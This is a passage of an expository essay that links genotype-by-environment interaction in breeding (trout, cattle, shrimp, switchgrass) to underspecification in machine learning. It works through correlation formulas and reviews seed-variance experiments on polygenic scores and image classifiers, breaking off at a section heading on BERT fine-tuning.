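
The trout company ultimately needs to know how many grams its customers gain when it selects fish at the station. The standard formula for this correlated response is

gain in environment 2 = i × h₁ × r_g × s₂

Here i is the selection intensity, or how many standard deviations of weight the chosen parents are above the average in environment 1. Only part of that superiority is inherited. Multiplying by h₁, the square root of the heritability in environment 1, gives the parents' genetic superiority in that environment, in genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by r_g gives their expected genetic superiority in environment 2, and multiplying by s₂ converts this to grams.

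Suppose the company breeds from the heaviest 10% of fish at the station, for which i is about 1.76. Heritability there, the genetic variance divided by the total variance of weights, is roughly 0.37. The next generation would be about 61 g heavier at the station, 23 g heavier in Germany and only 16 g heavier in Peru. Equally strong selection in Peru would add about 59 g there. If the company had relied on the age-based r_g of 0.91, it would have expected selection at the station to add 58 g in Peru and seen no reason to test fish on the lake.

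The forecast for Peru is uncertain because the estimated r_g of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.13. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5, which would mean a gain of between nothing and about 32 g. Even 32 g is little more than half of what direct selection would achieve.

The company could also make the environments more alike. Sae-Lim and colleagues mention that fish farmers already control day length with lamps, which might reduce the interaction if day length causes it. They suggest that changing conditions at the breeding station may be more practical than changing them at every farm.

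### How noise lowers a correlation

A simpler way to estimate r_g would be to average each family's weights separately on two farms, then correlate the two sets of averages. This can work because the sampling error of a family's average shrinks as more of its members are measured, so the average approaches the family's genetic value (Isik 2015, *Genetic Correlations*, course notes on forest genetics). With small families, however, the estimate is too low.

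Chance errors on one farm are unrelated to those on the other. They therefore increase the variance of the averages on each farm but add nothing to the covariance between farms. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations,

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where the two reliabilities are those of the family averages on each farm. Suppose heritability is 0.3 on both farms, true r_g is 0.8 and a breeder weighs ten fish per family on each farm. The family averages then have a reliability of about 0.64, so the expected correlation between farms is only 0.51. With 25 fish per family it rises to 0.65, and with 100 to 0.76.

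A breeder who knows the reliabilities can correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂). The multivariate model makes a similar correction by estimating the genetic and residual variances separately. Both corrections enlarge the sampling error along with the correlation, so they can't recover the precision lost to noise.

The three-laboratory mouse experiment shows how much noise can lower the correlation between environments. For time in the maze's open arms, two of the laboratories had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.52 between their own batches. If these figures are the reliabilities of a single batch, one batch from each of the two laboratories would correlate at only about 0.41, even if the strains' true order were identical in both places. Someone who ignored the noise would mistake this low correlation for substantial re-ranking.

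### The 0.80 threshold

Breeders usually worry about re-ranking when r_g falls below 0.80. Sae-Lim, Komen and Kause write in *Bias and precision of estimates of genotype-by-environment interaction* that lower values are commonly considered biologically significant, and *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions*, a study of pigs, credits the threshold to Robertson. The threshold is only a convention, and *Definition of Environmental Variables and Critical Periods to Evaluate Heat Tolerance*, another pig study, lists both 0.70 and 0.80 as common choices. If heritability is the same in both environments, an r_g of 0.80 means that a breeder who selects animals in one environment to improve performance in the other loses a fifth of the possible gain.

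A correlation of 0.80 may sound as though the order hardly changes, but it leaves room for many reversals. If genetic values in the two environments follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of pairs of genotypes that change order is

½ − arcsin(r_g)/π

with the angle in radians. To see why, take two genotypes at random and calculate the gap between them in each environment. These two gaps also have correlation r_g, and the pair changes order when they have opposite signs. On a graph of independent normal variables, each gap is positive on one side of a line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is the one whose cosine is r_g. The signs differ in the two opposite wedges between the lines, and the share of the circle in those wedges is the share of pairs reversed.

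| r_g | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.61 (station and West Virginia) | 29% |
| 0.53 (station and Germany) | 32% |
| 0.25 (station and Peru) | 42% |
| 0 | 50% |

Most of these reversals involve genotypes that performed similarly in the first environment. At an r_g of 0.80, two genotypes have a 43% chance of reversing order in the second environment if they differ by a fifth of a genetic standard deviation in the first, but only a 3% chance if they differ by 2 standard deviations. However, breeders often have to choose between genotypes that are close. At the same r_g, only about 56% of the genotypes in the top tenth in one environment are also in the top tenth in the other.

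*Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance* (Mota, Arikawa and colleagues, 2026) tracked r_g across a range of environments in Nellore cattle, a beef breed raised mostly on tropical pasture. The study used 200,258 records of whether heifers calved early and 299,885 records of whether cows calved again the next season. It ranked the environments by how heavy comparable yearlings grew in them. Between neighbouring environments r_g was close to 1, but it fell below 0.80 as the environments became less alike. Between the poorest and best environments it was only 0.18 for early calving and 0.15 for calving again.

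Of the 90 best sires for early calving, only 13 were among the best in poor, medium and good conditions, while 68 were among the best in both medium and good conditions. A breeder who tested sires only on medium and good pasture would therefore miss most of the re-ranking.

Both kinds of interaction were present. The genetic variance for early calving roughly tripled from the poorest to the best conditions. The correlation between intercept and slope was 0.71 for early calving and 0.50 for calving again. By Falconer's rule, re-ranking therefore accounts for about half of the variance in slopes for early calving and three quarters for calving again. But Mota and colleagues also fitted straight lines, and their lowest correlations are for the ends of the scale, where data are usually sparsest and the result depends most on the lines being straight. The general decline is therefore more believable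 than the exact figure of 0.15.

### How many families a trial needs

In *Estimation of genetic parameters and genotype-by-environment interactions related to acute ammonia stress*, Lu, Luan and colleagues (2017) found low genetic correlations for shrimp raised in just two environments. They raised 91 families in normal seawater and in seawater diluted to a sixth of its salinity, then exposed 40 juveniles per family in each to lethal concentrations of ammonia and recorded deaths every hour. Across 7,221 animals, r_g between the two salinities was 0.38 for survival to the point when half the animals had died, 0.39 for survival time and 0.54 for body length. All the standard errors were about 0.10, so all three correlations were clearly below 0.80.

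Two features of the design complicate this result. The ammonia concentration was 32 mg per litre in normal seawater but 18 in diluted water, so ammonia dose and salinity changed together. Each family also had its own tank at each salinity. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their heritabilities, because differences between tanks look like differences between families. It may also have lowered r_g. If a family had a good tank at one salinity and a bad one at the other, the analysis would count the difference as a change in that family's genetic performance.

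Smaller or noisier datasets often can't show whether r_g is below the 0.80 threshold. In *The superiority of multi-trait models*, the four correlations between pigs in Beijing and Fujian ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, with standard errors of 0.13 to 0.16. All are below 0.80, but within two standard errors of it. Estimates for some traits are much less precise. For the uniformity of body weight in trout, as opposed to weight itself, *Genetic (co)variance of rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) body weight and its uniformity* gives an r_g of −0.08 with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one.

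Each family supplies one point for the correlation, so weighing more fish from the same few families improves the estimate only up to a limit. *Breeding for robustness*, a study of tilapia, cites a recommendation of at least 100 full-sib families with at least 10 animals each for a trait with a heritability of 0.3. Suppose a breeder can weigh 1,000 fish on each farm and the true r_g is 0.8. By a rough large-sample formula, the standard error would be about 0.12 with 100 families of 10, 0.11 with 50 families of 20, and 0.15 with 10 families of 100. The formula is probably too optimistic for only 10 families. The same limit would apply to an experimenter who tests a few retrained models on very large datasets.

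The trout trial met the recommendation, with 100 families and roughly 18 to 29 fish per family at each site. Its estimate for Peru was more than four standard errors below 0.80, which is strong evidence of re-ranking. The estimate for Germany was just over two standard errors below 0.80, and the estimate for West Virginia was just under two. So even a trial of this size did not firmly establish that r_g between the station and West Virginia was below 0.80.

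## A thousand polygenic scores: why equally accurate predictors diverge

The simplest real case of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues present uses polygenic scores. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, which are places where people's DNA differs. It is a weighted sum of the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a particular version that a person carries at each variant. The model is therefore linear, which makes it much easier to analyse than a neural network.

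In the comparison with breeding, each candidate score corresponds to a genotype, the group of people on whom researchers test it is the environment, and its accuracy in that group is the trait. The people in such a study also have genotypes, but those are not the genotypes in this comparison.

### One representative from each cluster

People usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby variants are correlated. If one variant raises eye pressure, its neighbours will predict eye pressure almost as well, even if they have no effect themselves. Geneticists therefore often sort the variants into clusters of correlated neighbours and keep one from each. By convention they keep the index variant, the one most strongly associated with the trait in their data.

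D'Amour and colleagues tested how much this choice matters with data from UK Biobank, a large British health database. They sorted 4,054 variants into 129 clusters, using a squared correlation threshold of 0.5, and built 1,000 scores for eye pressure. One score used the index variant from each cluster, and the others used a variant chosen at random from each cluster. These scores are a tiny sample of the possible ones, since even two variants per cluster would allow about 7 × 10³⁸ combinations.

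The researchers trained the scores on data from 82,309 British people, and tested every score on 9,662 other British people and on 14,898 people they called "non-British", a label that covers many origins. All the scores were about equally accurate in the British test data, but their accuracy varied far more in the "non-British" data. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, with a 95% interval from 0.070 to 0.20. The index-variant score was the most accurate in the British test data but had no such advantage in the other group.

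By the formula in the previous section, a correlation this low means that about 45% of pairs of scores change order between the two groups, compared with 50% if the two orders were unrelated. But many of those pairs were nearly tied in the British data, so their order there must depend partly on which 9,662 people were in the test. This noise lowers the correlation, so the underlying relationship may be somewhat stronger than 0.135. The published interval is about as wide as sampling 1,000 independent scores would produce, so it describes the uncertainty about other scores built in the same way. A new sample of people could move the result by more than that.

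The wider spread in the "non-British" data probably arises because correlations between neighbouring variants depend on a population's history, and so differ between populations. A cluster's representative may track the causal variant closely in British people but loosely in others, while another member of the same cluster still tracks it well. Sampling noise is a poor explanation, because the "non-British" test group was the larger one.

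Populations can also differ in how common a variant is and in how strongly it affects the trait. A weaker effect of the causal variant would make every score that relies on its cluster less accurate, so it doesn't easily explain why the scores diverge. Differences in measurement are less of a concern, because UK Biobank recorded everyone's data in the same way. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* found that the accuracy of scores for blood pressure, body mass index and educational attainment can depend on people's age, sex or socio-economic status even when they share an ancestry. The "non-British" participants may have differed from the British ones in these respects too.

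The experiment therefore produced the touching pattern. It didn't establish rank reversals, because the scores were too close together in the British data.

### Two markers and three populations

An invented example shows how such a reversal could happen. Suppose a trait depends on a single cause, and a geneticist can observe two markers near the cause but not the cause itself. All three variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In population P, each marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the cause. Predictor 1 multiplies marker 1 by 0.9, and predictor 2 does the same with marker 2.

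If a predictor uses weight w on a marker whose correlation with the cause is ρ, its mean squared error is

error = 1 + w² − 2wρ

In population P this is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19 for both predictors. Marker 2's correlation with the cause is only 0.5 in population Q, and marker 1's is only 0.5 in population R. The predictors keep their weights from P.

| | Population P | Population Q | Population R |
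|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 1's correlation with the cause | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Marker 2's correlation with the cause | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Error of predictor 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Error of predictor 2 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

The predictors are equally accurate in P, but predictor 1 is much better in Q and predictor 2 is much better in R. Their reaction norms touch in P and cross between Q and R. An error of 0.91 is barely better than the error of 1 from guessing the average for everyone. Part of the error comes from the outdated weight, since the best weight for the weakened marker, 0.5, would reduce the error to 0.75.

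The rule of keeping one variant per cluster contributes to the problem. If the two markers are related only through the cause, their correlation in P is 0.81. Its square is 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5, so the rule would put them in one cluster and discard one. A predictor that gave each marker a weight of 0.45 would have an error of 0.11 in P, lower than that of either single-marker predictor. Its error would be 0.33 in both Q and R, lower than that of the worse single-marker predictor in each.

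With many clusters, the effects of choosing representatives at random partly average out. Suppose 129 independent clusters contribute equally to the trait, each with two markers like these, and in a new population one marker in every pair has weakened. A score with random representatives will include the weakened marker in about half the clusters. Its error will average 0.55 instead of 0.19, but the standard deviation from score to score will be only about 0.03. Most of the loss would be common to all the scores, as in a structural failure. The choice of representatives matters more when a few clusters account for most of the prediction.

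The complete reversal of ranks between Q and R is also a special case, because it requires the markers that stayed predictive in Q to be exactly the ones that fail in R. If R weakened an unrelated half of the 129 pairs, the correlation between the scores' ranks in Q and R would be about zero.

### A shift aimed at one model

The two markers have counterparts in neural networks that are harder to see. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, a simple network with one hidden layer. The developer draws the first layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden layer's outputs. If the network is large, models with different random draws have practically the same in-distribution risk. But for any one of them, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its risk while barely affecting a model from another draw.

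A linear model is enough to show why. Suppose each input consists of d independent numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them. Let e be the list of differences between the model's weights and the correct ones. The model's risk is then |e|², the squared length of e. Now suppose the distribution shifts by adding the same vector Δ to every input, while the correct weights stay as they were. The new risk is

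|e|² + (e · Δ)²

so the damage depends on how far the shift points in the direction of the model's own error. The random-feature analysis arrives at an excess risk of the same form.

Suppose two models' errors both have length 1, so each model has a risk of 1. A shift of length √2 along the first model's error raises that model's risk to 3. If the second model's error is at right angles to the first's, its risk remains 1. With 1,000 numbers per input, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so the second model's risk would rise by about 0.002. The shift is also small, with a length of about 1.4 compared with about 32 for a typical input.

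The two models are interchangeable until someone chooses a shift, so there must also be a shift that triples the second model's risk and leaves the first's almost unchanged. These two shifts correspond to populations Q and R. The models tie on the original distribution, but each has about three times the other's risk under one of the shifts, so their ranks cross.

This proves that crossings can exist, but it gives almost no information about how common they are. An adversary has to know the model's error to construct the shift. A shift of the same length in a random direction would add about 0.002 to either model's risk and leave them practically tied. Natural shifts, such as photographs getting darker or a hospital changing its scanner, change many input values together, so they are not random, but they are not aimed at a model either. Models may or may not differ in how they use those values,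 so we need experiments with real shifts to find out how often their order changes.

### Alleles that matter in only some places

Geneticists have had a similar argument about how often genes reverse their effects. *Biotic interactions promote local adaptation to soil in plants* describes two ways that alleles (alternative versions of a gene or other stretch of DNA) can adapt a population to its habitat. Under conditional neutrality, an allele is beneficial in one environment and makes no difference in another. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, also called a genetic trade-off, an allele that helps in one environment does harm in another.

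For two plants that differ in a single gene, conditional neutrality gives the touching pattern and antagonistic pleiotropy gives a crossing. Plants that differ in several genes can show a crossing without any antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose plant A carries an allele that adds 5 units of yield in the north and nothing in the south, while plant B carries an allele of another gene that adds 5 units in the south and nothing in the north. Plant A is better in the north and plant B in the south, although neither allele does harm anywhere. A breeder could breed the two together and get a plant that does well in both places. This would be impossible if one gene helped in the north only by doing harm in the south.

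In *QTL × environment interactions underlie adaptive divergence in switchgrass* (2019), Lowry, Lovell and colleagues counted how often each mechanism occurs in switchgrass, a tall North American prairie grass. They crossed two plants of southern origin with two of northern origin, then crossed the offspring to obtain 425 genetically different plants. They planted clones at ten sites, from southern Texas to South Dakota, and measured five traits over two years. They then looked for quantitative trait loci (QTL), which are stretches of DNA where inherited differences are associated with differences in a trait.

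The researchers found 78 QTL, 70 of which showed G×E. Across sites in the 2017 measurements, only seven of the QTL with G×E changed the direction of their effect. Many of the others affected a trait in one region and had no detectable effect elsewhere. Two QTL for biomass, for example, had effects at the six northern sites and none at the four southern ones. Genetic correlations for biomass were strongly positive between all pairs of sites. So cross-environment genetic correlations (r_g) can stay high even when almost every locus interacts with the environment, as long as the effects mostly keep their direction.

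Lowry and colleagues note that earlier field studies had found trade-offs at about 18% of QTL. In one search for variants associated with local fitness in the model plant *Arabidopsis*, only 12 of the 797 strongest candidates appeared at more than one site.

These counts probably understate antagonistic pleiotropy, because detecting it requires a significant effect in each of two environments, while an allele looks conditionally neutral if its effect is significant in only one. Suppose an allele helps in one environment and harms in another, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The trial will detect both effects only 64% of the time. Another 32% of the time it will detect just one, and the allele will look conditionally neutral. If the chance of detecting each effect is 50%, this mistaken result is twice as common as the correct one.

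Timing also matters. Both switchgrass measurements followed mild winters in the north. Most of the southern parent plants at the South Dakota site died in the colder winter that followed. The northern parents had survived well there, but had 83% and 53% mortality at the four Texas sites. At the level of whole plants, the survival ranking therefore clearly reversed between north and south, but survival was not among the five traits in the QTL analysis. Similarly, in a comparison of *Arabidopsis* from Italy and Sweden, selection against the Italian plants in Sweden was detectable in only three of five seasons.

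Some trade-offs are well established. Ågren, Oakley and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic mapping of adaptation reveals fitness tradeoffs in Arabidopsis thaliana*, crossed Swedish and Italian plants, grew the resulting inbred lines at both parental sites, and found loci with opposite effects on fitness at the two sites. Lee, Sanderson and colleagues, in *A large-effect fitness trade-off across environments is explained by a single mutation*, traced one such trade-off to a mutation affecting how plants prepare for frost, an ability that raises fitness in Sweden but lowers it in Italy. In yeast, *Differential Regulation of Antagonistic Pleiotropy in Synthetic and Natural Populations* reports abundant antagonistic alleles in a cross between two strains, with more of them between dissimilar environments than between similar ones. Part of the reason for finding so many may be that laboratory yeast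 is much easier to measure precisely than a field of grass.

### What underspecification resembles

Underspecification is closer to conditional neutrality, since the choice between marker 1 and marker 2 makes no difference in population P and a large difference in Q. Biologists who study local adaptation usually focus on alleles that are useful at home and neutral elsewhere. The differences between a developer's models, however, are neutral at home, on the training distribution, and have effects elsewhere, so they are more like the cryptic genetic variation that an unfamiliar environment exposes.

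Antagonistic pleiotropy resembles structural failure in machine learning, where the same feature helps a model in training and harms it in use, as surgical ink did for the skin-cancer model. A developer who only has to choose between underspecified models faces no such trade-off, because the models are equally accurate in training.

The developer needs outside information to make that choice. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that in-distribution performance can't identify the model that will do best on other data unless the developer adds assumptions. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, get the information from a few labelled cases in the new environment. Their method trains a network to produce several predictors that all fit the original data but disagree on unlabelled data from the new distribution, then asks for labels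 where they disagree most. In their example, every cow in the original photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One predictor may recognise the animal and another the background, and one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to tell them apart. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with 4 new labels than two methods of further training did with 128.

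The two-marker example shows why so few labels can be enough. Suppose a geneticist measures the trait in a few people from population Q and keeps the predictor with the smaller total squared error. If the variables are normally distributed and the markers are related only through the cause, the geneticist will pick predictor 1 about 73% of the time with one person, 93% with four and 99% with ten. But these labels show only which predictor is better in Q, and predictor 1 is the worse of the two in population R.

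## Image classifiers retrained with different random seeds

A geneticist can see how two polygenic scores differ by looking up which variant represents each cluster, but comparing the millions of weights in two image classifiers shows little about how they will behave. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained the same classifiers many times and compared the resulting models on several kinds of altered or unusual images.

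### Fifty ResNets and thirty BiTs

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with a standard held-out test set of 50,000 more. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took one copy of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. Each fine-tuning run continued training from the same weights.

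On the ordinary test, the ResNet-50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and the BiT models averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.09. The researchers then tested the models on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet's test photographs with artificial damage such as blurring. Accuracy fell for all the models, but by different amounts. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points for ResNet-50 on pixelated images and to 1.9 points for BiT on images with altered contrast, both more than 20 times the figure for undamaged photographs. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically be about 0.5 points apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones.

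These gaps are too large to come from the limited size of the test. If chance determined which models misclassified each photograph, the standard deviation of their accuracy over 50,000 photographs would be at most 0.22 points, whatever their average accuracy. The ResNets therefore differed in how accurately they classified pixelated photographs, although nothing in their training or ordinary scores distinguished them. The BiT result is slightly harder to attribute to the seed, because those runs also differed in how their new weights were initialized. Ten runs started them at zero, ten drew them from a uniform distribution and ten from a Gaussian one.

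Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not usefully predict accuracy on damaged ones, and D'Amour and colleagues could not distinguish the correlations from zero. They may have missed a modest relationship, because with 50 models the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. Noise in the nearly tied ordinary scores also lowers the correlations, as it did for the polygenic scores. Even so, a developer who has only the ordinary scores can't rely on the highest one to identify a ResNet that handles pixelation well.

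Averaging the models' predictions, a common practice that usually improves accuracy, didn't solve the problem either. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 ResNets was no more accurate than the best single one.

### A camera missing from the training data

Pixelation and altered contrast are artificial, but D'Amour and colleagues also tested a change that could easily happen in a clinic, the use of a new type of camera. They trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina taken with several types of camera, and kept one other type out of the training data for testing.

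Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten models had similar AUCs on the familiar camera types. Their AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar type than on most, but not all, of the familiar ones.

The models' calibration diverged too. A model is well calibrated if, among the eyes to which it gives a 70% probability of disease, about 70% are diseased. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two of the ten models, which had similar calibration on a familiar camera but noticeably different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability would therefore refer different numbers of people depending on which model it had installed. These two models illustrate the problem but don't show how large the difference would usually be.

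### ObjectNet and the permutation test

D'Amour and colleagues did find some relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that included zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

The models' accuracies on ObjectNet also differed by much less than on pixelated images, so the researchers used a permutation test to check whether the differences were real. The test can be pictured as a table with a row for each photograph, a column for each model, and a cross wherever a model is wrong. It shuffles the crosses within each row, so each photograph keeps its number of errors but the errors are assigned to random models. It then recalculates every model's accuracy and the spread between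 models, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled tables with a spread at least as large as the real one, which will be small if some models are truly better than others.

On ImageNet the p-values for the two groups of models were 0.203 and 0.474, so the differences between seeds were about what randomly distributed errors would produce. On ObjectNet they were 0.002 and 0.000 (to three decimal places). Some models were therefore better than others at recognising objects in odd positions, though they all performed about equally well on ordinary photographs.

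If the BiT models' differences on ImageNet were pure noise, they could not predict accuracy on ObjectNet, yet the correlation was 0.47. The models may have differed slightly on ImageNet, with the permutation test too weak to detect it with only 30 models. The three ways of starting the new weights could have produced such a difference by making one group of ten a little better on both tests. Alternatively, the true correlation may be close to the bottom of its interval.

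### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports ImageNet accuracy gaps of about 0.5 percentage points between the best and worst of 50 seeds for two kinds of network, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Many researchers regard an improvement of that size as significant, so the gaps look alarming. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether such gaps show that some seeds produce better models.

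Jordan's main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 held out for testing. Jordan trained a small ResNet on it 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the training data each time. The models averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test photographs, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

The simplest check was to split the test photographs in half. If a lucky seed produces a better model, that model should do well on both halves. The models in the top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best model on the first half was not above average on the second. A developer who retrains the model many times and keeps the highest-scoring one would therefore gain almost nothing on new photographs.

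The gaps in test accuracy arise because two models that are equally accurate over all possible photographs can still make their mistakes on different ones, so a particular test set will happen to suit one of them better. Jordan found that whether a model classifies one photograph correctly is almost independent of whether it classifies another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the models would get both right, and 21.83% did.

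If all errors are independent, the variance of accuracy between models is

noise variance = (1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

where n is the number of test photographs and eᵢ is the share of models that get photograph i wrong. This is essentially the variance that the permutation test produces by shuffling. For the CIFAR-10 models, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Jordan proved that subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance, with a tiny adjustment for the size of the test, gives an unbiased estimate of the real variance between models. The method resembles the breeders' correction for noise, but it uses the results on individual photographs. The real standard deviation came out at only 0.033 points.

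Jordan also explained why the noise has the size it does. Suppose that 70% of retrained models label certain photographs "cat" and 30% label them "dog". Groups of trained networks are usually well calibrated in the sense that about 70% of such photographs really are cats. A randomly chosen model is then wrong about them 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The variance for a single photograph, eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, exactly half of that. The same holds for any other split, so with two categories

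noise variance = error rate / 2n

A two-category classifier with a 5% error rate and 10,000 test photographs should therefore vary by about 0.16 points between seeds, even if every seed is equally good. Across 511 two-category tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10, this formula predicted the spread accurately (R² = 0.996). A developer needs only one trained model to use it. With more than two categories, the same reasoning gives only a lower bound on the spread.

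Seeds are this close to equal only if training goes well. When training lasted 4 epochs instead of 64, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points, so some runs were much better than others. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, raised the observed standard deviation only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that it made the real variance five times as large.

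Models with equal accuracy can also behave differently. After 128 epochs, two models with different seeds gave different answers to 5.19% of the test photographs. When Jordan kept the seed the same and multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, the resulting pairs of models disagreed on 5.14%. Full training amplifies any small difference at the start, so the seed is not a special source of variation.

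### One thousand ResNets on shifted photographs

Jordan's second experiment is the closest large follow-up to D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet work. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and tested them on five sets of images. Their average accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test was 71.0%. The table gives the standard deviation between models after subtracting the noise.

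| Test set | Contents | Real standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the ordinary held-out test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected by the original method | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches and line drawings | 0.257 |

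On the ordinary test, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, so almost all of the spread was noise. This fits the permutation test's result for the 50 ResNet-50 models, whose spread was nearly the same. Noise of this size would also produce about the half-point gap seen between the best and worst of 50 seeds.

On the three shifted sets, the models differed at least five times as much as on the ordinary test. This larger, independent experiment supports D'Amour and colleagues' central claim that models which tie on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Even on sketches, two randomly chosen models would typically be about 0.3 points apart, which few users would notice. Jordan didn't test damaged images, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the far larger spread on pixelated ones. How much the choice of seed matters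 depends on the particular shift.

Jordan relates the pattern to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who distinguish shifts that stay within the range of the training data from shifts that go beyond it. In the second case, the training data don't determine how the model should respond, so the response depends more on the model's starting weights. The two-weight model in the first section is a simple example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues derived their result for a simple logistic regression. Jordan's figures are consistent with it, since ImageNet-V2 stays close to the training data and sketches don't. This doesn't prove that the theory explains the pattern, and Jordan elsewhere calls the reason unknown.

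Among the 1,000 models, doing well on one shift mostly did not predict doing well on another. The only substantial correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at about 0.37 (R² = 0.14), and both contain many sketch-like images. Every other pair of test sets had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value. Performance on ordinary ImageNet was not significantly correlated with performance on ObjectNet. A correlation of 0.22, which D'Amour and colleagues found for ResNet-50, would have been unmistakable with 1,000 models.

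Noise is much less of a problem when comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet-Sketch, because the models really differ on both. The correlation between their scores on the two was only about 0.03, so a model that beats another on sketches is almost as likely to be worse as better on ObjectNet. This is good evidence for rank reversals, which a comparison with the held-out test could not provide because the models tied on it. It also means that robustness to distribution shift is not a single quality of these models, just as growing well is not a single quality of a trout family that does so in Washington State but lags in Peru.

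By contrast, models with different architectures often keep much the same order when the data change.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment of D'Amour and colleagues on a current vision model with dozens of seeds. Recent studies that check for seed effects tend to use very few runs. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, repeated fine-tuning with three extra seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less for two of the models and 0.014 for the most variable one, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's AUC was 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 over the new ones. With only three runs, and assuming normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

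These seed differences matter when researchers claim that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on seed variances from earlier medical-imaging studies to show that such claims need stronger evidence once variation between seeds is included. The simulations involve no retraining, so their results depend on how well the earlier studies measured the variance.

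Seeds can also change how long a model trains. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 of ImageNet's categories, with three seeds for each training method. Each run ended automatically once accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. Two runs of one method that differed only in their seed stopped after 145 and 290 epochs. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Across 15 runs of this method and its variants, the correlation between robustness and the stopping epoch was 0.978.

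Accuracy under that method varied by 5.6 points between seeds, so these runs were not tied and don't show underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. Experimenters still have a reason to check that retrained models have all finished training before they attribute a difference in robustness to the seed. However, some researchers define robustness as how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict, and by that definition Ponnock found that longer training made the models less robust.

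The most extreme recent figures concern certified robustness, which means a program can prove that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. On one dataset, the seeds' scores on two sets of test data had a correlation of 0.963, so the differences between seeds were real and not noise in the test. On another dataset, the correlation was 0.455. If that figure also comes from only ten models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the ranking carried over.

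## Language models retrained with different random seeds

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. Each stage has its own random seed. The 30 BiT image classifiers in the previous section all started from one pretrained network, so the differences among them came only from chance in fine-tuning. Some researchers have also repeated the pretraining of language models and found that chance at that stage affects how fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar data, sometimes more than chance in fine-tuning does.

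### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

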